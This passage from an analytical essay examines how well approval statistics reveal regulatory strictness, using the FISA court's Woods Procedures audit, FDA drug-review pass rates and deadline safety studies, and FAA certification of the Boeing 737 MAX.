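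To find out whether the case was exceptional, the inspector general's staff visited eight FBI field offices and picked 29 applications concerning Americans that the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reported the first results. The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four applications, and for three of these it did not know whether a file had ever existed. In each of the other 25, the staff found statements that the file contradicted or failed to support, on average about 20 per application.

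The full results are in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021). The FBI had broken its own rules in all 29 applications. After checking the auditors' findings against its other records, the government told the court of 209 errors in 27 of the applications, including 4 errors it considered material. Another 209 statements lacked proper support in the Woods File, but the FBI later found it elsewhere. The FBI also searched for the files behind more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020, and at least 183 files were missing or incomplete.

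### Engagement and detection

The revision figures measure engagement, which means reading an application and pushing back on it. Detecting what is wrong with it is a separate ability. The court was clearly engaged in the years the audit covers, since it denied 76 applications in full or in part in 2017 alone. But it still approved all 29 applications in the audit's sample with their errors.

One of the four material errors shows how this can happen. An application stated that the target had expressed support for a certain organisation, but left out FBI evidence that the target had made the remarks to provoke a reaction from law enforcement officers. A judge could have questioned the target's link to the organisation, asked for a shorter order and added a reporting requirement, but only someone who checked the case file could have found the omission.

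Other courts get some help with this from the opposing party. As Clarke notes, a defendant in an ordinary criminal case can usually challenge wiretap evidence at trial, but almost nobody challenges the surveillance court's orders afterwards. The court can appoint outside lawyers to advise it, and made seven such appointments in 2024, but the law calls for them mainly on new legal questions and large surveillance programmes. They do not routinely check the facts about individual targets.

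The audit does not show what share of errors the court catches. The auditors looked only at approved applications, so they could not count the errors that the court's questions had already removed. Because they selected the sample by judgement, its error rate can't be projected onto other applications. They also did not set out to look for omissions, so the applications may have had problems beyond the 209 errors.

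### The reply that few errors mattered

The FBI and the Justice Department answered that the errors were mostly small and that none had affected a finding of probable cause. The FBI said it had flagged 64 of the roughly 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications it rechecked, or 2.4%, and considered one material. Many of the errors were trivial. One application quoted a person as saying "will be ready" when the document had "I'll be ready". One field office complained that agents were being pushed to produce "picture perfect" binders at the expense of the facts that matter to a court.

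This reply deserves consideration because the court's standard is probable cause, which an application with a wrong date can still meet. If the department's assessment is right, the sampled applications contained many errors, but none was wrongly approved.

There are reasons for doubt, however. The lawyers who decided which errors were material work for the Justice Department division that files the applications. They classified as non-material an application's statement that the target had returned from the specific country that worried investigators, when the supporting document named a country on another continent. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General also objected to the FBI's public emphasis on misspellings and slightly wrong dates, because 124 of the 201 non-material errors known at the time were of other kinds. In 30 instances, FBI field staff insisted that a statement was not an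 error, but the department's lawyers later decided it was. Staff had dismissed one of the material omissions as "subjective".

Earlier internal checks had been equally reassuring. Horowitz's auditors read 34 reports by FBI and Justice Department reviewers, who had found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications and treated none as material. FBI reviewers had found about 250 of these problems, but the department's lawyers, who are supposed to decide what is material, had never formally received the FBI's results.

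The sample is also too small to rule out occasional serious failures. Suppose one approved application in 50 lacked probable cause, or about 140 of the roughly 7,000 from 2015 to early 2020. Even a random sample of 29 would then contain none of them 56% of the time. The two conceded failures in the Crossfire Hurricane case prove that such approvals happen, but investigators examined that case because it was controversial, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

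The Justice Department has since changed its own checks. Its lawyers used to tell field offices in advance which applications they would review, which gave agents time to find missing documents. The lawyers told the court they would stop giving this notice. In May 2020 they also began checking a sample of applications for relevant facts that agents had left out. A judge who sees only the application cannot check for such omissions, however many revisions the court demands.

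## US drug approval: first-round decisions, deadlines and later safety problems

Companies must send the FDA their trial data, so its reviewers can check far more of an application than the surveillance court's judges can of theirs. Carpenter and Ting used later warnings and withdrawals as signs of false approvals. Researchers have also used them to test whether the FDA makes worse decisions close to a deadline.

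### From the first trial to approval

A company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people in the United States. In 2025 the agency's drug center received more than 3,000 requests to begin such tests, about 12,300 trial plans and more than 4,500 requests for meetings, according to FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Companies therefore have many chances to learn what the reviewers expect before applying for approval.

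Once a company applies, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* found that the agency turned away 73 of 1,180 new drug applications (6.2%) at this stage. The study covered 103 letters telling applicants of such refusals, some of them about new uses for approved drugs. Applicants publicly disclosed at least one of the FDA's reasons for only 11 of the 103.

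If the application gets past this check, the FDA aims to decide within 6 months for priority drugs, which may significantly improve on existing treatments, and within 10 months for standard ones. It has promised to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications. For drugs with a new active ingredient and for new biologics (drugs made from living material), these periods start when the 60-day check ends, so the deadlines fall about 8 and 12 months after submission. If the company submits a major amendment, the FDA can extend the deadline by three months, but only once per round, according to AgencyIQ's *CDER’s latest novel drug approvals report*.

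The FDA ends the round by either approving the drug or refusing approval in a complete response letter, which lists what is wrong or missing. After a refusal, the company can resubmit, and the FDA aims to answer within two or six months, depending on how much there is to review.

The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* gives the history of each application it approved in fiscal 2025, the year to September 2025. Ryoncil, a cell therapy from the company Mesoblast, needed three rounds of review. The FDA refused it after 8.0 months, and Mesoblast took 28.0 months to resubmit. The FDA refused it again after 6.0 months, Mesoblast took another 11.2 months to resubmit, and the FDA approved it 5.4 months later. The process lasted 58.6 months, but the FDA had the application for only 19.4 of them and met its deadline every time.

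The FDA refused an HIV combination pill from Cipla eight times before granting it tentative approval in the ninth round, 78 months after submission. Tentative approval means that a drug meets the FDA's requirements but patents or similar rights still block its sale. A final pass rate would not show the eight refusals.

### Where weak drugs drop out

Most drugs that fail do so before the company applies for approval. In Carpenter and Ting's development data, companies submitted about one in six of the drugs that had got beyond preclinical work. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014) covers all new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States) that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA eventually approved 222 of these 302 drugs, or 73.5%, according to the summary in IntuitionLabs' *FDA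 Novel Drug Approvals 2026* (2026).

Multiplying the two shares suggests that about 12% of drugs entering human trials reach the market. The usual industry estimate is roughly 10%. The 12% figure is crude because the two datasets cover different periods and some drugs in the first were still in development.

On these figures, about 83 of every 100 drugs drop out before submission and only 4 or 5 after it, so the FDA's pass rate leaves out about 95% of the failures. The FDA is not responsible for all the early failures, because companies also abandon drugs they don't expect to sell. But many drugs fail in trials that the law requires, as Carpenter and Ezell's account of approval regulation would predict.

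### Why first-round pass rates range from 50% to 87%

In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76% of the 49 priority applications and 68% of the 80 standard applications filed in fiscal 2024, for a combined rate of about 71%. These figures are preliminary.

The annual report describes the 76% in one place as a share of applications filed and in another as a share of applications approved. It must be a share of those filed, because the share of approvals is higher. The report lists 25 priority applications from the previous year that the FDA approved in fiscal 2025, and 23 of them (92%) had passed in the first round. The 76% leaves out applications that the FDA refused to file. If the agency still refuses to file 6.2% of applications, the combined first-round pass rate is about 66% of everything submitted.

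Other published rates differ widely. The table sets them beside the rate for drugs that eventually won approval, where the data allow it.

| Period | What the rate counts | Published first-round rate | Rate among approved drugs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2012 | All new molecular entities submitted | 50% | 68% |
| 2008–2017 | New drug applications, excluding approvals after an extended review | 54.1% | unknown |
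| 2013–2023 | New molecular entities, probably only approved ones | 87% | 87% |
| Fiscal 2024 | All applications filed | 71% | too early to say |
| 2025 | Novel drugs approved that year | 85% | 85% |

IntuitionLabs, a company that sells AI services to drug makers, treats the rise in the first-round approval rate from 50% to 87% as a major change in how the FDA works. About half of the rise probably comes from a change in the denominator. The 50% is 151 of 302 applications, including 80 that never succeeded. The same 151 make up 68% of the 222 drugs that the FDA eventually approved.

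The 87% appears to count only approved drugs. It is close to the 85% that the FDA reports for the drugs it approved in 2025, and it is high for a share of all applications. Between fiscal 2015 and 2023, first-round approval rates among all filed applications ranged from 69% to 89% for priority drugs and from 50% to 67% for standard ones. If so, the like-for-like increase is 19 percentage points (from 68% to 87%) instead of 37. Better applications, more advice before submission or a lower standard could each explain the remaining increase.

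Another difference is that the 54.1% must include new versions of older drugs, because it is based on about 824 applications in ten years, far too many to be new molecular entities alone. It also leaves out approvals that came after a major amendment had extended the review. In fiscal 2025, at least 9 of the FDA's 104 first-round approvals came after such an extension. If the share was similar in the earlier period, including such approvals would raise the rate from 54.1% to about 59%.

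A rate based only on approved drugs is a poor guide to strictness because it leaves out drugs that the FDA refused and companies then abandoned. If the FDA became stricter and permanently refused drugs that it would previously have approved in the second round, the share of approved drugs that were approved in the first round would rise.

### What the refusals show

The FDA reports that in 2025 its drug center approved 46 novel drugs and sent 19 complete response letters refusing 18 novel drugs. It approved 39 of the 46 in the first round, which gives the 85% in the table. Including the letters, 46 of 65 decisions (71%) were approvals. The FDA does not report how many of the 18 refused drugs were in their first round. If all of them were, the first-round pass rate would be 68% (39 of 57), so the true rate was at least that high.

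For 2024, Citeline's *Podium Finish* counted 77 decisions on novel drugs and biologics, including 16 complete response letters (21%). That count includes decisions by a second FDA center, which handles vaccines and gene therapies. If the drug center sent all 16 letters, they made up at most 24% of its decisions, compared with 29% in 2025. Refusals therefore probably became more common, but three extra letters are weak evidence of a trend.

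The drug industry negotiates the terms of the review programme with the FDA every five years, and it cares whether refusals are increasing. In December 2025 the two sides argued over the same annual figures, according to minutes from FDA (2025). Industry representatives said the first-round approval rate had fallen and proposed new measures for tracking reviews. They complained about questions and labelling comments that arrive late in the review and can lead to a refusal.

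The FDA replied that refusals had fallen by 10% after it introduced its current review programme for novel drugs, and had been steady for twelve years. It acknowledged a rise for biologics between 2020 and 2022, and attributed most of those refusals to manufacturing problems. It also pointed out that its agreement with the industry sets no target for approvals or refusals, because each decision depends on the data. This is a good reason not to set one, since the FDA could meet a target by approving weaker drugs, which would make the pass rate an even worse measure of the quality of the review.

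The reasons for refusals are more informative than the number of refusals. A study cited by IntuitionLabs examined 43 novel drugs that received a complete response letter and later won approval between 2020 and 2024. Problems with manufacturing sites featured in 65% of cases, and problems with the product's chemistry or manufacturing controls in 51%. The median time from letter to approval was 1.28 years. These refusals protected patients from badly made drugs, but they are weak evidence of how closely the FDA examines whether a drug works. The sample probably over-represents manufacturing problems because it excludes drugs that were never approved after a refusal, and a company can usually fix a factory more easily than a failed trial.

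In 2026 the FDA refused drugs over both manufacturing problems and inadequate trial evidence. In July it refused a liver cancer combination from Elevar Therapeutics after an inspection found deficiencies at a manufacturing site. In January it refused tabelecleucel, a cell therapy from Pierre Fabre and Atara Biotherapeutics, for the second time. The FDA had previously accepted the design of the main trial, which had no comparison group, but it now considered that trial inadequate for approval. A pass rate would count this decision as one more refusal, without showing that the FDA had changed what it would accept as evidence.

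Until recently, outsiders usually had to rely on a company's account of why the FDA had refused its drug. In September 2025 the FDA began publishing its complete response letters, which give the agency's reasons, so outsiders can now compare the two. There is still no overall first-round approval rate for 2026. The FDA's drug center had approved 29 novel drugs by 24 July, according to IntuitionLabs, but calculating a rate also requires the number of refusals.

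### Review times and reviewer hours

In the 1970s and 1980s, critics complained more about how long the FDA took to approve drugs than about the drugs it refused. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act introduced application fees in 1992, and the FDA agreed to deadlines in return. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the act to 9.9 months in the years after a further law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

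Since then the median has hardly moved. From fiscal 2016 to 2025 it was 8.0 months for priority drugs in most years, and between 10.2 and 12.0 months for standard drugs in every year except fiscal 2023, when it rose to 15.0. The FDA says this was because more of that year's applications were for novel drugs, which have a longer deadline, and many of those had three-month extensions. Eight and twelve months are the priority and standard deadlines for novel drugs, and fifteen months is the standard deadline with an extension. The median therefore reflects the FDA's deadlines and doesn't measure how much work the decisions took.

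Reviewer hours are a better measure of effort. Over the three years to September 2025, the FDA spent an average of 7,849 hours on each application for a novel drug or biologic, and 2,922 hours on each of the other applications. The first figure is nearly four years of full-time work for one person, whereas a patent examiner spends about 18 hours on an application. Both FDA averages were about 2% higher than a year earlier. The agency divides the hours its staff report by the number of applications submitted, so a drop in submissions can raise the average even if reviewers don't read the files more closely.

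The FDA shows signs of strain. In December 2025 it told industry representatives that it had lost an estimated 20% of its reviewers over the past year, while applications and meetings had increased. A three-year average of hours would be slow to show the effect. An RBC Capital Markets analysis, which IntuitionLabs cites from Endpoints News, found that 78% of approvals in the second half of 2025 came on time, compared with a historical range of 85% to 90%.

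The FDA reports a much better figure for 2025, with 44 of 46 novel drugs (96%) approved on time. Both figures can be right because RBC's covers only half the year and includes new uses of existing drugs. AgencyIQ found that the drug center met at least 95% of its deadlines for new molecular entities every year for about a decade before 2023, so 96% is not unusual for these drugs. The FDA's annual report has data only up to September 2025, and the final figures for that fiscal year will be in the next report, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Dashboards*.

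A missed deadline, like a long review, may mean that the office is short of staff or that reviewers took extra time to resolve a doubt. If they had instead approved the drug on time with the doubt unresolved, the statistics would have looked better.

### Approvals pile up before the deadline

The FDA faces no legal penalty for a late decision, but Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and when it does, it considers whether the agency has met its deadlines. The share of the FDA's spending on drug reviews that these fees paid for rose from about half in 2008 to 77% in fiscal 2025.

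*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) argues that this pressure to decide is strongest just before the deadline. After that, the application can no longer count towards the 90% target, so there is less reason to hurry.

The study covered 1,034 new molecular entities that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, it estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug still pending, relative to a baseline, adjusting for the drug center's staff size and the company applying. The table gives these relative approval rates around each deadline.

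| Drugs | Two months before the deadline month | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6-month deadline | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 12-month deadline (submitted 1993–1997) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10-month deadline (from 1997) | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Before 1992 there were no such peaks in these months. For standard drugs, the peak also moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did. It is hard to explain this without the deadline, although the fall after the 10-month deadline was not statistically significant.

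The FDA now makes most first-round approvals of standard applications just before the deadline. In fiscal 2025 it approved 22 such applications for novel drugs and biologics in the first round. Nineteen of the approvals came between 11.5 and 12.0 months after submission, in roughly the last two weeks before the usual deadline. One came at 10.8 months and two were late.

### The 2008 study and the FDA's objections

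A pile-up of approvals near a deadline is harmless if the reviewers have finished their work and are only waiting to sign. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for evidence that some approvals were rushed. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, they studied 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, including 97 that the FDA had approved within two months of the deadline. Of those 97, 14 (14%) later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, compared with 7 (3%) of the other 216.

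The FDA objected at once because its own database showed different approval times and it could not reproduce the results. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the drug center, said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The study had put fewer than a third of its drugs in that group. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. An FDA spokesperson said managers had received permission earlier that year to miss a deadline if necessary.

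Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, and colleagues set out the agency's criticisms in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study. Carpenter accepted some of them and corrected the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% later had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's records. He also published his raw data and a 151-page memo.

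| Version | Approved near the deadline | Severe problems | Other drugs | Severe problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 14% | 216 | 3% |
| Corrected | 88 | 15% | 226 | 5% |

The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from more than four to about three. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few reclassified cases could noticeably change the result. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 18 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

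Throckmorton's objection may depend on which deadline one counts. The 2012 paper measures time from the first submission, and the earlier study probably did the same. This method puts a drug in the comparison group if the FDA refuses it once and then approves it on the last day of a six-month resubmission deadline. If the FDA counted such drugs as approved at the deadline, it would have found many more approvals at the deadline.

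### The 2012 reanalysis

The 2012 paper repeated the comparison with more outcomes and more adjustments. It covered 337 new molecular entities approved between 1993 and 2007, and counted a drug as near the deadline if approval came in the deadline month or the month before. The analysis adjusted for the year of submission, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the number of the company's earlier approvals. It also allowed for a different underlying rate of problems in each of 137 diseases, since cancer drugs and allergy drugs carry different risks.

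| Later event | Drugs approved near the deadline, compared with others |
|---|---|
| New black box warning | 3.3 times the odds |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds |
| Safety alerts | about 1.7 times as many |
| A dosage form leaves the market | 1.5 times the odds (not statistically significant) |

The safety alert figure comes from a smaller set of 247 drugs approved after 1995. All of these estimates are imprecise. The paper's standard errors give 95% intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for black box warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The interval for withdrawals is so wide because they are rare.

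Carpenter and colleagues also used matching, comparing each drug approved near the deadline with drugs that were similar on the measured characteristics and leaving out drugs without a good match. Matching makes the result depend less on the exact form of the statistical model. The estimates varied between versions of the analysis, and not all were significant, but none showed significantly fewer safety problems near the deadline.

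The paper suggests that a possible mechanism lies in the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and may consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector general, FDA staff said they had too little time for debate at this stage, and the inspectors described a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Committee review appeared to be even rarer for drugs approved near a deadline, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore weaker than the evidence for the safety association.

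### What a causal reading needs

Drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier from the start, in which case their additional safety problems would not by themselves show that deadlines cause harm. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, while a drug with worrying data will take them until the deadline. Adjusting for novelty and disease accounts for some of this difference, since both are related to risk, but no dataset records how worried the reviewers were.

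The comparison group complicates this objection. It includes early approvals, which may well have been the easy cases, but also drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, often because it had refused them once. Those were presumably difficult cases too, so if difficulty were the whole explanation, they should also have had many safety problems. But they went through another round of review, in which the company could supply more evidence or accept a stronger warning from the start. The extra rounds may therefore explain part of the difference. If so, the finding would be evidence for the value of revision requests, and a longer deadline might achieve little.

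The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing a drug in a complete response letter. A rushed reviewer with serious doubts can do this and get another six months when the company resubmits. This limits the harm a deadline can do. It also means that the approvals near a deadline are a selected group, and the study has no data on the refusals.

Comparing drugs at the same point in the review, with and without a deadline, avoids some of these problems. Carpenter and colleagues compared approvals near the deadline with approvals in the same months of reviews before 1992, and the results supported their main finding. If slow reviews were simply a sign of risky drugs, the earlier drugs should have had similar problems. However, the two groups of drugs come from different decades, and the FDA may have become better at detecting hazards or more willing to add warnings.

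The 1997 change in the deadline for standard drugs, from 12 months to 10, allows a closer comparison. Drugs approved in month 12 were no longer being approved at the deadline, so if rushing to meet it causes harm, their safety record should have improved. The two groups would be only a few years apart, but each would contain few drugs, and severe problems are rare, so the result might be inconclusive.

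The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs, and drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The deadlines plausibly caused some of those problems, but the data do not establish this. Carpenter said in 2008 that nobody could point to a single drug and say that two more months would have made the difference. Even if the effect is real, the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because patients also suffer when an effective drug arrives late. Carpenter recommended relying less on deadlines and hiring many more reviewers.

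Repeating the study on recent drugs would be difficult. Of the 22 standard novel drugs and biologics approved in the first round in fiscal 2025, 20 were approved near the deadline by the 2012 paper's definition and two were late, so there were no early approvals for comparison.

### Reviews in one or two months

Under its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, the FDA is now trying to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two for companies whose products serve national health priorities. In 2025 it completed the first of these reviews, approving Augmentin XR, an extended-release version of an established antibiotic. The approval allowed the drug to return to the market during a shortage.

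That approval gives little evidence of how well the FDA could review a novel drug at this speed. If the work still took 7,849 hours, about 23 people would have to spend two months on nothing else, compared with about 4 people over a year. An application for a new version of an older drug, at 2,922 hours, would need about 8 people for two months. The agency might manage this for a few products by moving staff from other reviews, which would then slow down or get less attention. It has fewer reviewers to move now that a fifth of them are gone.

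A faster review could also involve fewer hours, either because reviewers had already seen much of the data or because they checked less. The turnaround time would be the same either way. Later safety problems might distinguish the two cases, but black box warnings can come years after approval, and a small programme would produce few such warnings.

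## Aircraft type certification: near-certain approval and delegated checks

Aircraft certification has no review rounds that an outsider could count, as drug review does. The FAA and the manufacturer work through the design together for years, and a manufacturer that keeps going nearly always gets a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft built to that design also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate.

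### From application to certificate

The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, or for an amended one if the aircraft is a new version of an approved model. The manufacturer and the FAA then agree on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. For a new version, this list can include older rules for parts that have changed little. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX was the 12th model derived from it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

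When the rules don't fit a new feature, or the FAA and the applicant disagree about what a rule requires, the FAA opens an issue paper that records the problem, each side's position and the eventual solution. The FAA may write a special condition for the feature, accept another way of reaching the same level of safety or grant an exemption.

The manufacturer also writes certification plans, which set out how it will show that the design meets each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. Before the flight tests that count towards approval, the FAA issues a type inspection authorisation, which allows its own staff to take part. Someone must then make a finding of compliance for each rule, a formal judgement that the evidence is good enough. A large airliner needs thousands of these findings, and the FAA issues the certificate when they are complete.

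Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the 737-10, the longest 737 MAX, had made 972 test flights totaling about 2,060 hours. Boeing still had to finish its development assurance reviews, which check whether the methods used to design a system were rigorous enough to prevent mistakes that tests can miss.

### Why the pass rate is close to 100%

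If a finding fails, the manufacturer can supply more evidence or change the design and try again. It has good reason to persist because it has usually sold many of the aircraft already. Boeing had 1,555 orders for the 737-10 when the FAA certified it, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). A manufacturer with a hopeless design would probably give up before the FAA formally refused it.

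Suppose a design needs 2,000 findings, and each independently has a 99% chance of passing the first time. The chance that all of them pass is 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion, and on average 20 fail. A stricter regulator might fail 2% of findings instead of 1%, for an average of 40 failures. In both cases, the manufacturer fixes the problems and gets its certificate. The final pass rate is therefore 100% under either regulator, and the first-round pass rate for whole aircraft is practically zero, so only the number of failed findings shows which regulator is stricter.

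### Checks by the manufacturer's own employees

The FAA makes only some of the findings itself. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a company can set up a unit of its own employees to certify on the FAA's behalf. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company, and in May 2025 it renewed the unit's authority for three years. Delegation saves the FAA a lot of work. The company's engineers often know the design better than anyone at the agency, but they depend on the company for their pay and careers.

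The share of findings that the FAA keeps for itself can mislead an outsider about how strict the review is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 findings contain a hidden serious fault, FAA engineers catch 90% of the faults in the findings they make, and the company's engineers catch 60% in theirs.

| Findings the FAA keeps | Faults among them | Faults caught, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, chosen at random | 1 | 6.3 |
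| 50%, chosen at random | 5 | 7.5 |
| 10%, chosen for risk | 8 | 8.4 |

In this example, the FAA does better checking a well-chosen tenth of the findings than a random half. But to choose well, it has to know which features are new and dangerous, and it learns this mainly from the manufacturer.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the 737 MAX in January 2012, according to the Department of Transportation, and the FAA granted it for the first version, the 737-8, just over five years later, on 8 March 2017. The length of the review gave outsiders no obvious reason for suspicion. A 737-8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada did, and lifted the order in November 2020.

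Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. A false reading activated MCAS more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

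The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had planned by June 2013 to describe MCAS as part of "speed trim", a function the 737 already had. Presenting it as a new function would have meant more certification work and possibly more pilot training. An internal email shows that a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the plan. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have attracted closer attention from the FAA.

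In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and made it more powerful. A 2020 review by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing had not reported to the FAA "the scope and potential safety impacts" of these changes, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Courthouse News adds that government staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

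The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that included the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, had come to a similar view in October 2019. It concluded that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments, through separate groups, which made it hard for anyone at the agency to judge the system as a whole.

The FAA also delegated more of the certification plans to Boeing's unit as the programme went on. A rising share does not prove neglect, because a regulator may reasonably delegate more once it is satisfied with the manufacturer's approach. But here the FAA was deciding what to delegate from an incomplete description.

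### A fault that Boeing's own staff had noticed

The committee's evidence suggests that the problem was what happened after Boeing's employees found faults in its aircraft, rather than their ability to find them. In 2016 one of the employees representing the FAA raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data, which were central causes of both crashes. He did not pass the concerns on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately.

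Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and that he considered the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA this result and had no legal duty to do so.

The delegated review detected at least part of the problem, but nobody with the power to refuse the design heard about it. The committee also describes cases, on several Boeing designs, in which FAA managers overruled, at Boeing's request, technical staff who had judged a feature unsafe or non-compliant. Changing the amount of delegation would not have helped in those cases, because the FAA's own specialists had already objected.

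The committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, accuses the FAA of "regulatory capture". Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. If it did, the standard was too low, and better detection alone would not have been enough. But the FAA relied partly on what Boeing had told it when it judged that the aircraft complied, so this defence does not show that the review worked.

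The committee also cites a draft survey of FAA safety staff from February 2020, in which 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work. The second crash, almost a year earlier, may have influenced the answers.

### Certification times since the 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and it limits delegation until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It also sets new requirements for the systems that alert pilots to faults.

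Total review times before and after the law are hard to compare because the start of a review can be unclear. For the 737-7, the smallest MAX, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7* (Ryan, 2026) dates the start of certification to 2018, while the FAA (2026) refers to "almost a decade" of review. The table therefore counts from each aircraft's first flight. It includes the 777-9, the first model in Boeing's new 777X family of larger jets.

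| Aircraft | First flight | Certificate | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 1.1 |
| 737-7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | 8.4 |
| 737-10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 5.3 |
| 777-9 | January 2020 | None by early December 2026 | 6.9 so far |

The 737-7 took more than seven times as long to certify as the 737-8, even though it is a shorter version of the same aircraft. The FAA's approach clearly changed after the crashes, but so did Boeing's circumstances, and data on three aircraft from one troubled manufacturer are not enough to separate the two effects. A better test would compare these aircraft with other manufacturers' aircraft that the FAA reviewed in the same years.

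### How much of the delay was Boeing's own

The history of the 737-7 allows a rough division of its 100 months.

| Period | Months | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 to March 2019 | 12 | Early test flights |
| March 2019 to November 2020 | 20 | Grounding of the 737 MAX and redesign of MCAS |
| November 2020 to December 2022 | 25 | Pandemic and move to new certification procedures |
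| January 2023 to August 2026 | 43 | Redesign of the engine anti-ice system and remaining safety work |

The grounding came from a fault in Boeing's design, although a better review would have found it before 2017. The later delays are harder to attribute. Slotnick (2026), in *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 after years of delays*, writes that the 737-7 and 737-10 seemed on course for approval by the end of 2022. He attributes the further delay to new requirements for all newly certified jets, and quotes the FAA, which blamed "complex technical issues" and its review of the design and safety testing. In ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026), the head of Boeing's airliner business mentions technical challenges, the pandemic and the new procedures.

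The requirement for a new alerting system probably explains little of the last 43 months. AeroXplorer's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-7 After Nearly Decade-Long Review* recounts that the law's original deadline would have forced Boeing to redesign parts of both aircraft, but Congress later granted an exemption. Flight testing did not limit the pace either, since the 737-7 made only 441 test flights, or fewer than five a month.

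The anti-ice system seems to have mattered more. Boeing discovered that it could overheat in rare conditions and weaken the structure around the engine inlet. The FAA had certified the 737-8 and 737-9 with the same system before anyone identified the defect, according to Aviation A2Z's *boeing 737 max 7 and 10 enter final certification stages* (2026). Airlines kept flying those aircraft, and Boeing plans to retrofit them with the new design. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption for the 737-7 but withdrew the request in January 2024, soon after a panel blew off a 737-9 in flight.

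This part of the delay therefore required both a design fault and a refusal to certify a new model until Boeing had fixed it, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage was due to stricter review. Boeing's design faults contributed to the 20 months of grounding and probably to much of the last 43 months. The case for stricter review as a separate cause is strongest for the 25 months in between, but the pandemic also slowed work then.

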